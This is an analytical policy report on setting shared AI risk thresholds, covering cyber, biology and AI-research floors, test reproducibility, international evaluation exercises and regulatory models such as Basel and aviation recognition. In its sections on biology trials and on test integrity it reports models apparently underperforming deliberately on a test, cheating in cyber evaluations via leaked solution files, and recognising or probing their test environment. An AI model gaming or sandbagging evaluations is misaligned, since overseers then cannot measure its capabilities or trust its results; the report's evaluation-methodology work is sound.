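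The comparison with the law also mixes two quantities. The legal figure is for damage from a single incident, while $67.9 billion is an annual total. Ten thousand frauds of $250,000 each would add up to $2.5 billion without any of them coming near the legal definition. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and use $1 billion only as a rough point of reference, but the result depends heavily on which quantity is used. Only two of their pathways, disruption of critical infrastructure and national-scale compromise, cause more than $1 billion of harm per success. On their inputs, AI adds 0.0026 successes a year in those two pathways combined, or about one every 380 years. The same model would therefore exceed a $1 billion limit on annual harm by a factor of 68, but would be expected to cause a single incident of that size very rarely. The estimate for single incidents is no more reliable than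 the annual total, since the inputs for highly skilled attackers are also guesses and some ransomware attacks do far more damage than the average. But a regulator who wants to use expected harm has to specify whether the threshold limits annual harm or harm from a single incident.

Anterola and colleagues reply that their lowest floor does not depend on the dollar sum. It requires extra safeguards once a model completes the whole simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with the computing budget and test harness fixed in advance. No model had done this before 2026, so the floor marks a visible change in capability, and revising the harm estimates would not move it. They also argue that zero is easier to defend than a success rate such as 5 percent, which somebody would have to justify. Higher floors would cover models that find unknown software flaws by themselves and models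 that break into well-defended targets without help.

The reply works as a defense of the floor, but it also means that the common unit wasn't used to set it. The floor is an ordinary capability threshold with a shared test. It would still have been useful in April 2026, when OpenAI rated its GPT-5.5 model High and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the same simulated attack, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold. The floor would have required extra safeguards for both models.

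### Why biological weapons have no number yet

All three terms in the formula lack data for biological weapons. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that N is effectively zero, nobody has observed how often a complete attempt succeeds, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Insurance claims and crime reports can eventually correct a wrong estimate for ransomware, but no such record exists for engineered pathogens, so the inputs remain expert judgement, however carefully researchers collect them.

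An attack also has several stages, from planning to laboratory work to release, and the attacker has to succeed at all of them. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only two stages, and that an attacker has an 80 percent chance of getting the plan right and a 1 percent chance of managing the laboratory work. The overall chance of success is then 0.8 percent. A model that made the plan perfect would raise this only to 1 percent, while a model that raised the chance of success in the laboratory to 5 percent would raise it to 4 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a model's knowledge of biology is a poor measure of the risk unless that knowledge also helps with the hardest stage.

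Existing tests mostly measure planning, the easier part of an attack, and frontier models already score close to the maximum on planning questions. The practical stages have few agreed tests. Anterola and colleagues looked for a test that models had not already mastered, that more than one organisation had validated, and that covered an attack from start to finish. They found none that met all three conditions.

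Anthropic's trials, in which people write laboratory protocols with and without a model's help, come closest to a common measure. Scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without a model, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just short of the factor of two that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Evaluators then judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and had no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall may be noise. The newer model may also have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. Because the trials aren't standardised, outside groups can't repeat them to check.

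So Anterola and colleagues specify how to set a floor instead of setting one. Experts would estimate, with ranges, how much a model helps at each stage, and a computer simulation would repeatedly combine the estimates. The floor would apply if, at the 90th percentile of the results, the model multiplied an attacker's chance of success by more than a preset ratio, such as two. The gain would have to come from the stages that currently stop attackers, which are mostly physical or depend on hands-on skill. This condition needs regular review because laboratory automation and specialised design tools are already making those stages easier.

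Even a finished floor would leave a gap, because it is aimed at mass-casualty attacks, while the American laws start at just over 50 deaths. An attack could easily kill more people than that and still be far too small for the floor to cover.

### Automated AI research: measuring speed instead of harm

Fully automated AI research has no precedent, so nobody can confidently list the ways it could cause harm. Its main danger is that it could make every other risk grow faster than people can respond. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a floor based on speed, which a model crosses if it causes AI to progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months.

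To apply the floor, an assessor first measures progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index can keep rising after models have mastered the older benchmarks, as long as someone adds harder ones. The assessor then calculates the trend, which is the slope of a company's scores over a fixed period, either 2024 alone or 2018 to 2024. To test for a break from that trend, the assessor takes the company's latest record-setting model and an earlier one released at least three months before, calculates the gain in points per year, and divides it by the trend.

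They tried this on Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's own version of the index. The score rose 16 points in 357 days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (from 122 to 138), and 16 points in 134 days between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview (from 145 to 161). The ratio of the two rates is 357 ÷ 134, or about 2.7, well short of five. However, they read the scores off a chart, and the trend is based on only two models. If each score could be off by one point, the ratio could be anywhere from 2.1 to 3.4.

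OpenAI's threshold is five times the normal pace of progress for "several months", whereas Anthropic's is twice the normal pace for a year. Anterola and colleagues show that the two produce the same amount of extra progress if "several months" means three. Doubling the pace for twelve months adds 1 × 12 = 12 months of normal progress, and multiplying it by five for three months adds 4 × 3 = 12.

The two thresholds still give very different results over time. A company that made four years of trend-rate progress every year would never cross the common floor, but it would cross Anthropic's threshold in the first year if AI was responsible. Anterola and colleagues deliberately chose the less demanding version because a floor is meant to be something every company has already accepted. A second test for slower, sustained acceleration would close the gap with little added burden.

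### What METR's November figures imply

METR published two sets of figures in November 2026 that are relevant to the floor. The first is about time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days. Dividing the old doubling time by the new one gives how many times faster than trend this is. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gives three candidates for the old doubling time.

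| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Current pace as a multiple of the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 1.8 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 1.2 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 0.8 |

Progress has therefore either almost doubled in speed or slowed down, depending on the starting year. It is far below five times the speed of any of these trends, since five times even the slowest would mean a doubling every 39 days. The comparison is rough because METR has since changed its tasks, and because the trends cover the whole industry while the floor applies to each company separately.

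The doubling time holds up fairly well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that it moved by less than 10 percent in every reanalysis. It is less clear that each doubling is an equal step. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed through the easy range between 2023 and early 2025, so trends that start in those years may look faster than they were, and a later acceleration would be harder to see.

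The second set of figures is a closer match because it covers a single company and uses Anthropic's version of the same index. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. All of these are below the common floor of five, so Anthropic has not crossed it.

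Anthropic may well have crossed its own threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration looks already crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). If she is right, the strictest company's threshold has been crossed while the shared measure is less than halfway to its limit.

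Anthropic's threshold also requires AI to be a substantial cause of the acceleration, which the common floor does not measure. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI and thinks faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. The estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. *Over eight months of progress in two* raises the possibility that the jump at Mythos Preview came partly from a one-off move to a larger model, or from tuning to Anthropic's internal benchmarks. Anterola and colleagues answer that a sharp acceleration deserves extra precautions whatever caused it, because existing defences have less time to catch up. That is a good reason to leave causes out of the common floor, especially as outsiders can rarely establish them.

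Outsiders may not be able to measure the speed well either. Mowshowitz notes that the case for acceleration is weaker from public models alone and becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A company could also put off crossing the floor by delaying a release, so an auditor would need to know when a model became available internally. The three measures that show acceleration in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* are also concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers, and progress elsewhere may be slower.

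### Capability thresholds informed by risk, and shared tiers

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung suggested a more modest role for expected harm in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use risk estimates to work out which capabilities would exceed it, and then base its release decisions mainly on tests for those capabilities. Anterola and colleagues place their own cyber calculation in the second step. This arrangement suits uncertain evidence because people can argue over an estimate once, in public, while setting the threshold, instead of repeating the argument under commercial pressure before every release. Two governments could also agree on a capability threshold for different reasons, one because it expects many small crimes and the other because it fears a single disaster.

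A capability threshold goes out of date when circumstances change. If hospitals improve their defences or criminals get better tools, the same capability carries a different risk, and someone has to estimate that risk again.

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo et al., 2025) proposes a shared scale on which each tier stands for a level of risk. This would help authorities that can't agree on a limit. If Japan required extra safeguards from tier 3 and Brazil from tier 4, a developer could use one assessment to tell whether each country required them. The tiers in the EU's Code of Practice can't be used this way, because each developer defines its own.

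A tier also has the advantage of implying less precision. Cyber estimates that vary by a factor of ten can't distinguish $60 billion of added harm from $70 billion, but they may be good enough to separate tiers that are each ten times as severe as the one before. Models near a boundary would still cause disputes. If tiers were divided at $10 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion, Anterola and colleagues' figures would put Mythos Preview in one tier with the central baseline and in the next tier up with the highest baseline. The tiers would also need an agreed method of estimation, or two assessors could use the same label for quite different risks.

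### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

All of these approaches depend on what the assessor compares the model with. The assessor can compare it with a world without AI, the tools available in a fixed year, or what people can already get today. The last comparison gives the marginal risk, which is the risk that one more release adds. Companies that measure risk relative to their competitors, as OpenAI does, are using marginal risk, which is reasonable for a single decision.

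If a threshold limits only the risk that each new model adds, total risk can keep rising even when every release complies. Suppose a regulator permits any model that adds less than $1 billion a year to the expected harm from existing models. One company releases a model that adds $0.9 billion. That model becomes part of the baseline, so when a competitor releases a somewhat stronger one, it too adds only $0.9 billion. After ten such releases, all of them permitted, expected harm is $9 billion a year higher.

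A fixed baseline prevents this. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons, for example, compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. Anterola and colleagues insist on a fixed period for their research floor for the same reason, since a trend that was continually re-estimated would speed up along with progress and might never show a break. A fixed baseline also fits ordinary risk management, in which, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), organisations judge risks against criteria they have set beforehand.

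Fixed baselines get harder to use as they age. By 2030, few people will be able to say what a novice could have done with the tools of 2021, and nearly every new model will be so far above that level that the comparison will no longer identify the worrying releases. An assessor can avoid most of this problem by reporting both the total risk compared with a fixed year and the risk the model adds to what is already available. The added risk is a fair measure for the individual developer, while the total shows whether the overall situation is still tolerable. A government or joint body would have to track the total, because no single company causes it or can reduce it alone. Assessments that cross borders have to state their baseline. A model that adds little compared with today's tools may add a great deal compared with those of 2021, so two regulators who used different baselines and compared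 only their final verdicts would think they disagreed about the model.

The baseline in the cyber calculation could shift by accident. The $500 billion is an estimate of current cybercrime, which may already include some that AI made possible. If AI added $68 billion of harm a year, a new survey would eventually show about $568 billion of cybercrime, and anyone who adopted that figure as the updated baseline would no longer count the first $68 billion as added harm. To keep counting it, researchers would have to separate AI-assisted crime from the rest, which is difficult because the victim of a phishing email usually can't tell whether the criminal used a model to write it.

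## Making tests give comparable results

A shared unit or baseline only helps if two assessors who test the same model get similar results, and competent testers often don't. Even one institute can publish two answers. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. A later round gave 6 of 10. The institute had received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model), according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

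Results also depend on the computing budget, the test harness (the software, tools and settings used to run the model), the language of the test, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. Standardizing these removes much of the disagreement between institutes, but two institutes can still reach opposite verdicts by chance when a model is near a threshold.

### Results on the 32-step cyber range

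Anterola and colleagues base their lowest cyber floor on the simulated attack. It has 32 steps on a network of around 20 machines and would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Nobody defends the network while the model works. In the results Anterola and colleagues compiled, every model except the oldest had a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt.

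| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 (10 million tokens) | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

GPT-5.5's score has changed too, since AISI later gave it as 3 of 10.

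Raising a model's token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. A tester who allows a tenth of the tokens could therefore honestly report that a model can't finish the attack, even though another tester has seen it do so with the larger budget. Anterola and colleagues fix the budget at 100 million tokens for this reason. That makes results comparable, but a model that fails at 100 million tokens may still succeed for an attacker who uses more.

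AISI has since tested later models on Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra finished 12 of 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra finished 11 before an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth.

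AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. A tester using the public version might record a zero because the model refused the task. Both results would be correct, but AISI's would measure the model's ability, while the other would measure how the product behaves. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, so another institute that built the range correctly might get a lower score.

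### Why competent testers disagree

Testers have to choose between testing every model under the same conditions and testing each under the conditions that suit it best. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the international network of government AI institutes, recommends always scoring models the same way. It allows prompts and settings to vary when the aim is to find out what a model can do, because a prompt that works badly on one model reveals little about that model's ability.

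Thresholds for dangerous capabilities usually call for testing a model under the conditions in which it performs best, since a determined attacker will look for them. The result then depends partly on how skilled and patient the tester is. For its shorter cyber tasks, AISI instead gives every model the same simple harness and a cap of 2.5 million tokens. It acknowledges that this understates what models can do. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can manage. An authority could reasonably ask for both a standard run to compare models and a best-effort run to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold.

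The best evidence on which settings matter comes from a joint exercise the network ran in 2025. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the British, EU and Australian institutes tested two open models on two sets of hacking puzzles, Cybench and Intercode. They ran ten attempts at each puzzle and generally varied one setting at a time.

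The choice of puzzle set mattered most. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, affected only one model, whose Intercode score fell by about 39 percent as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15.

Doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens also made almost no difference, which seems to contradict the results from the cyber range. This is probably because the 2025 models used extra tokens badly. One kept going without making progress, and the other often gave up early. Recent models benefit much more from large budgets, so a limit that was generous for last year's models may be too low for this year's. Anyone who writes a fixed budget into a standard will have to revise it.

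Faults in the test environment can matter as much as deliberate choices. A keyword search found signs of such faults, such as missing files or timeouts, in 13 percent of one model's failed Intercode attempts and 40 percent of the other's. In one puzzle, 4 of 10 attempts failed because the instructions gave the wrong file name. A stronger model might have worked around these problems, but an institute that had fixed them would have reported higher scores.

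Scoring rules can change the result even when two testers have identical records. On Intercode, two models each solved some puzzles in some attempts but not in others. This happened on 49 percent of the puzzles for one model and 57 percent for the other. A tester who counts a puzzle as solved after one success in ten attempts will report a much higher score than one who averages all ten. On the cyber range, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex tie at zero if testers count completions, but Opus 4.6 is ahead by about five steps on average if they count steps.

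### One success in ten attempts

Anterola and colleagues count a model as crossing the lowest cyber floor when the exact lower confidence bound on its completion rate is above zero. They chose this rule so that the verdict would not depend on a single noisy run. The true completion rate is the share of attempts that would succeed in a very long series, and the lower bound is the smallest true rate reasonably compatible with the results. With the usual 95 percent interval, it is the true rate at which the model would do at least this well only 2.5 percent of the time. For 2 successes in 10 attempts, the interval runs from about 3 to 56 percent.

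With exactly one success in n attempts, the lower confidence bound p satisfies 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.975^(1/n). That is 0.25 percent for ten attempts and 0.0025 percent for a thousand, and it is above zero for any number of attempts. With no successes, the bound is exactly zero. A rule that requires the lower bound to be above zero therefore requires only one success, whatever the confidence level.

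"At least one completion" is still a defensible minimum, since a model that can't do a task won't complete it even once. But a single run in which the model cheated or got an accidental head start would also meet that minimum, so someone should read the full record of any lone success before acting on it.

Chance matters most for models that succeed rarely. Suppose a model's true completion rate is 5 percent and its attempts are independent. Ten attempts will all fail with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. If two institutes each make ten attempts, the chance that one sees a success and the other doesn't is 2 × 0.60 × 0.40, or about 48 percent. A tester needs 59 attempts for a 95 percent chance of at least one success.

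| True completion rate | Chance that ten attempts all fail | Chance that two institutes disagree after ten attempts each | Attempts for a 95% chance of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 17% | 299 |
| 5% | 60% | 48% | 59 |
| 20% | 11% | 19% | 14 |
| 60% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 4 |

Two institutes would disagree about models that are just becoming able to complete the attack, which are the ones an early warning should detect. They would almost never disagree about a model as capable as Mythos Preview.

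The rule also gets stricter as the number of attempts grows, so a company that wants to stay below the floor has a reason to run few attempts. Anterola and colleagues require testers to fix the number in advance, which prevents a company from stopping early when the results look good. The company could still plan only five attempts, but a shared minimum number of attempts would solve that problem.

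Ten failures are also weak evidence that a model is below the floor, because the exact interval for 0 of 10 extends to 31 percent. Anterola and colleagues list a success rate below 5 percent for models that failed all ten attempts. Establishing that would take 59 failures in a row, because a model with a true success rate of 5 percent has a less than 5 percent chance of failing all 59 attempts.

A single success would not be enough under a rule that required the lower bound to exceed 5 percent, but such a rule would have its own borderline cases. With ten attempts, two successes give a lower bound of 2.5 percent and three give 6.7 percent. GPT-5.5 would have been below the threshold in AISI's first report and above it in the later one.

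Running more attempts is a better solution, and institutes that use the same procedure can pool theirs. Thesis9 puts the computing cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on Zero Energy at about $50, so 59 runs at that price would cost about $3,000. Slower and failed runs would cost more, but the total would still be a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model.

### The network's joint testing exercises

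Governments have practised testing together through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In late 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). It has published three joint exercises. The first was a pilot by the American, British and Singaporean institutes in November 2024, and the latest is from July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (November 2026) found no later one and notes that the United States did not take part in the 2025 agent exercise.

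In February 2025, the network tested whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that members translated more than 6,000 prompts. Singapore's institute then tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 with the prompts in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. Another model judged the answers, and people who knew each language checked them.

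Safeguards were generally a little weaker in languages other than English, but stayed within about 10 to 15 percent of the English results. They were weakest against attempts to bypass them. Literal translation made some prompts unrealistic, since few real users would write a Telugu prompt with an English name in it. The main results came from a single run per language, so small differences between languages may be noise.

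The July 2025 exercise moved on to testing agents, through the British-led hacking tests described above and a larger set of tests led by Singapore. In the larger set, Seah and colleagues gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, this time including Hindi but not Cantonese or Malay. Some tasks were requests for help with fraud, and others tested whether the agent would leak private information. The larger model behaved safely in 33 to 57 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 14 to 35 percent.

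A model could look safe in this exercise because it was incompetent. On the tasks about private information, the smaller model scored 8 percentage points higher in Farsi than in English. Canadian researchers examined the records and concluded that it was worse at using its tools in Farsi, not more careful. They expect models to become less safe in Farsi as the models improve. A regulator who compared only the pass rates would have concluded that the smaller model was more careful in Farsi.

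The judge models were another source of disagreement. One differed from the human annotators on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. Both were usually too lenient, though in Mandarin they were stricter than the annotators. Two institutes using different judges could therefore publish quite different pass rates from the same transcripts.

These exercises improved shared methods more than they tested whether institutes can reproduce each other's results. Singapore's institute ran the main language tests for all participants, although Japan and Australia independently repeated the 2025 tests in Japanese and Mandarin. Several institutes could check reproducibility more directly by separately testing the same frontier model under one written procedure and comparing their results before publishing them. In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart,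 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluated Kimi K3 together. AISI reports that they found the model's hacking abilities behind those of leading closed American models.

### Standards for test procedures

The US standards agency, NIST, has gone furthest in writing down how to run such tests. Its AI 800-2 covers automated benchmarks for language models and agents. CAISI, part of NIST, released it as a draft and took comments until 31 March 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. A companion document, AI 800-3, covers statistics. Its main advice, according to Future Ethics, is to choose an explicit statistical model and disclose the model's assumptions. This would help with the sampling problem, because testers would have to state whether a score describes only the tasks in the test or also similar tasks outside it.

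The network's own guide, published in July 2026, builds on AI 800-2. It asks testers to do the following, among other things:

- Record the model version, the company serving the model, the code version, the prompts, the settings and whether safeguards were on.
- Keep full logs, run several attempts per item and report the uncertainty.
- Adjust prompts on one set of questions and report results from another, so that the tester doesn't tune the test to its own answers.
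- Check a sample of an automatic judge's decisions against human ones.

The company serving the model matters because some providers run compressed versions or allow less text, which can change the results without anyone noticing.

If two institutes followed the guide and still disagreed, they could compare records to look for the cause. However, the guide excludes agent tests, safeguard tests, and trials of how much a model helps people. The network's most detailed guidance therefore doesn't yet cover the cyber range or the biology trials, on which the most serious thresholds depend. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that members will turn to agents next.

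Formal international standards are further behind. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the existing ISO/IEC standards on AI risk management mainly address narrow AI systems. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories' evaluations to be reproducible and valid outside the test, but it doesn't prescribe a common procedure.

### Easy tests, secret tests and models that notice

A test stops being useful for comparing models once they all do well on it. Cybench was difficult for the two models in the 2025 exercise. A year later, the best score was about 93 percent, and Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench as a measure. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected Zero Energy to last "for a lot longer". A floor such as "at least one completion" still works after every new model has crossed it, but authorities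 then need harder tests for the higher floors. When they replace a test, they should run some models on both the old and new tests so that the results remain comparable.

Testers also need to keep questions private, since a model that has trained on the answers will score too high. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST's platform grades models on exclusive data. But secrecy makes results harder for others to check. Canada's AI safety institute recommends selective disclosure, in which the evaluator publishes a test's purpose and method but withholds the questions and any dangerous details.

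The US government's hacking tests fall well short of that. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for them in August 2026 (Stanciuc 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). It later declined to hand over key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). A foreign authority that received only a pass or fail from these tests could not tell what budget, harness or scoring rule was used.

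Models can also distort test results by cheating. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Typical shortcuts, according to NAAIMES, include looking up answers online and finding solution files left in the test environment. An institute that doesn't read the logs will count cheated runs as successes, so it will tend to report higher capabilities than one that does.

Some models recognise that they are in a test. In the 2025 exercise, one agent went along with a request to create a fake identity while describing the task as a simulation. In a separate AISI experiment, an agent in a supposedly isolated environment worked out the institute's name and inferred who was operating it. This awareness could skew results either way, since a model may behave better because it suspects that someone is watching, or do something harmful because it thinks nobody will get hurt. Realistic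 tools reduce the problem, but a model that doesn't mention testing may still have noticed it.

### Who can run the tests

These tests require computing power, engineers and often a developer's permission to switch off safeguards. Many countries lack these. In the 2025 hacking tests, only the British, EU and Australian institutes ran the models, while those of Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. Kenya also wrote ten fraud tasks for the Singapore-led part of the testing. France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to first identify which results would change a decision, and to start with light tests. But the network's guide leaves open whether less demanding versions of a test count as good practice.

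Smaller countries can therefore become dependent on tests that others designed and ran. The large institutes also depend on smaller countries, especially for language expertise. Judge models disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so someone who speaks the language has to check whether an agent refused a harmful request.

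## Relying on another authority's rules and assessments

A country that can't run its own tests has to decide how far to trust someone else's. *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (Chin, Raho and colleagues, 2025), a UN University report funded by the Chinese AI company SenseTime, describes legal interoperability as a "third way" between fragmented and uniform rules. In practice this covers several arrangements, and the tighter ones avoid more duplicated work but spread one authority's mistakes further.

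| Form, from loosest to tightest | Who decides what is safe enough | What the parties exchange | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching table | Each authority | Translations of each other's terms | Similar words hide different requirements |
| Shared disclosure form | Each authority | Companies' answers to the same questions | Answers are vague and nobody checks them |
| Common floor | All together for the minimum, each alone above it | An agreed minimum and a way to measure it | The minimum is low, or each country measures it differently |
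| Mutual recognition | The authority that made the assessment, within agreed limits | Assessments | One authority's error reaches every country that relied on it |
| One rule for all | A single lawmaker or regulator | Nothing needs translating | A bad rule applies everywhere and is hard to change |

### Matching tables and shared forms

Regulators often call a matching table a crosswalk. In 2023, Singapore and the United States published one that matches Singapore's AI Verify testing framework with NIST's risk management framework, and neither country had to change its rules.

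*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison between the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta and international risk management standards such as ISO 31000. Under the standards, an organisation should set "risk criteria" for judging how significant a risk is. The closest match in a company framework is a threshold, but company thresholds often describe a capability without linking it to severity or likelihood. A regulator who saw the two terms in the same row of a table might wrongly assume that somebody had estimated the risk. Some rows would have one side empty, because several companies provide for incident reports, which ISO 31000 does not explicitly cover. A table would also need frequent updates, since ISO reviews its standards every five years and companies rewrite their frameworks much more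 often.

With a shared disclosure form, every company answers the same questions. The main example is the reporting framework that the OECD launched in February 2025 for the Hiroshima Process, the G7's voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Companies describe, among other things, how they identify risks, secure their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. The twenty organisations that filed in the first round included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, several large Japanese firms such as NTT, NEC and Fujitsu, and some much smaller organisations that don't train frontier models.

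The filings are easier to compare in layout than in content. Most answers are free text, so one company can describe a particular test in detail while another writes that it tests thoroughly. The form doesn't specify a test harness, number of attempts or severity scale. A reader can learn whether a company says it has outside testers, but can't work out which of two models is more dangerous. Filing is also voluntary, so a regulator can infer very little from a missing report.

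Governments that disagree about rules can still use the form as a starting point. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that OECD secretary-general Mathias Cormann, at a meeting in New Delhi in February 2026, named coordinated transparency and incident reporting as the most important safety infrastructure to develop now. Adding a few required numbers to the form, such as the token budget and the number of attempts behind each dangerous-capability result, would make the filings much more useful without obliging any government to act on them.

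Companies can also do the matching themselves by writing one safety framework for several laws. The EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 both call for a document that sets thresholds, explains how the developer assesses risks and describes its safeguards. The Code covers harmful manipulation, which California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out, and requires measurable tiers. A framework that meets the Code on those points and adds California's requirements, such as publication, could satisfy both.

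California can penalise a large developer for not following its own published framework. A commitment written to satisfy EU regulators could therefore become enforceable in California, which gives cautious developers a reason to keep a separate framework for California and promise less in it. Anthropic already keeps its SB 53 compliance framework separate from its main policy, though it may have other reasons.

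### A common floor and the Basel accords

Banking has used a common minimum since 1988. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, agreed that international banks should have capital of at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets. Capital is roughly the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors are affected. The Committee has no legal power, so each country writes the minimum into its own law and may be stricter, as Switzerland has been with its largest banks.

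The amount of capital a bank needs depends on its risk weights. A bank with €100 billion of loans at an average risk weight of 50 percent has €50 billion of risk-weighted assets, so under the 8 percent floor it needs €4 billion of capital. If it can justify a weight of 25 percent for the same loans, it needs only €2 billion, which halves the protection under the same floor.

A revised accord in 2004 allowed large banks to estimate their own risks with internal models. In 2013, the Committee published the results of a test in which banks assessed the same hypothetical portfolios. Their estimates differed enough to move a bank's reported capital ratio from 10 percent to as little as 8 or as much as 12. The Committee later required banks using internal models to report total risk of at least 72.5 percent of what a standard formula gives.

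A shared AI threshold has the same weakness. If the threshold is "can complete a simulated attack on a company network", a developer that tests with a tenth of the tokens others use is less likely to find that its model crosses it, which in effect gives the developer a lower risk weight. Anterola and colleagues were right to attach a measurement procedure to their floor. Basel's experience suggests also having every developer run one standard test alongside its preferred one, so that outsiders can see when the results differ.

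The Committee also sends reviewers to check whether members' laws match the accord. In 2014 they rated the EU's rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades. The EU remained a member and kept most of the rules in question. Other countries can use these reviews to judge how much to trust a member's numbers, but the reviews can't make the member change its rules.

### Recognising another authority's assessment

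California's SB 53 allows one-way recognition of federal incident-reporting rules. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements for reporting critical safety incidents are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and California treats it as complying with the state's reporting duty. A developer that makes this declaration and then breaks the federal standard also breaks California law. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard stops being equivalent.

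This design is careful because California decides what counts as equivalent and can reverse that decision. It covers only incident reporting, so a federal standard for safety frameworks would not replace California's. It also has no provision for accepting European reports.

Aviation relies on recognition far more. The Chicago Convention of 1944 obliges countries to accept each other's airworthiness certificates if the requirements behind them meet an agreed international minimum. For a new design, the authority in the manufacturer's country does most of the assessment and other authorities check selected parts. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and the European authority accepted it the same month.

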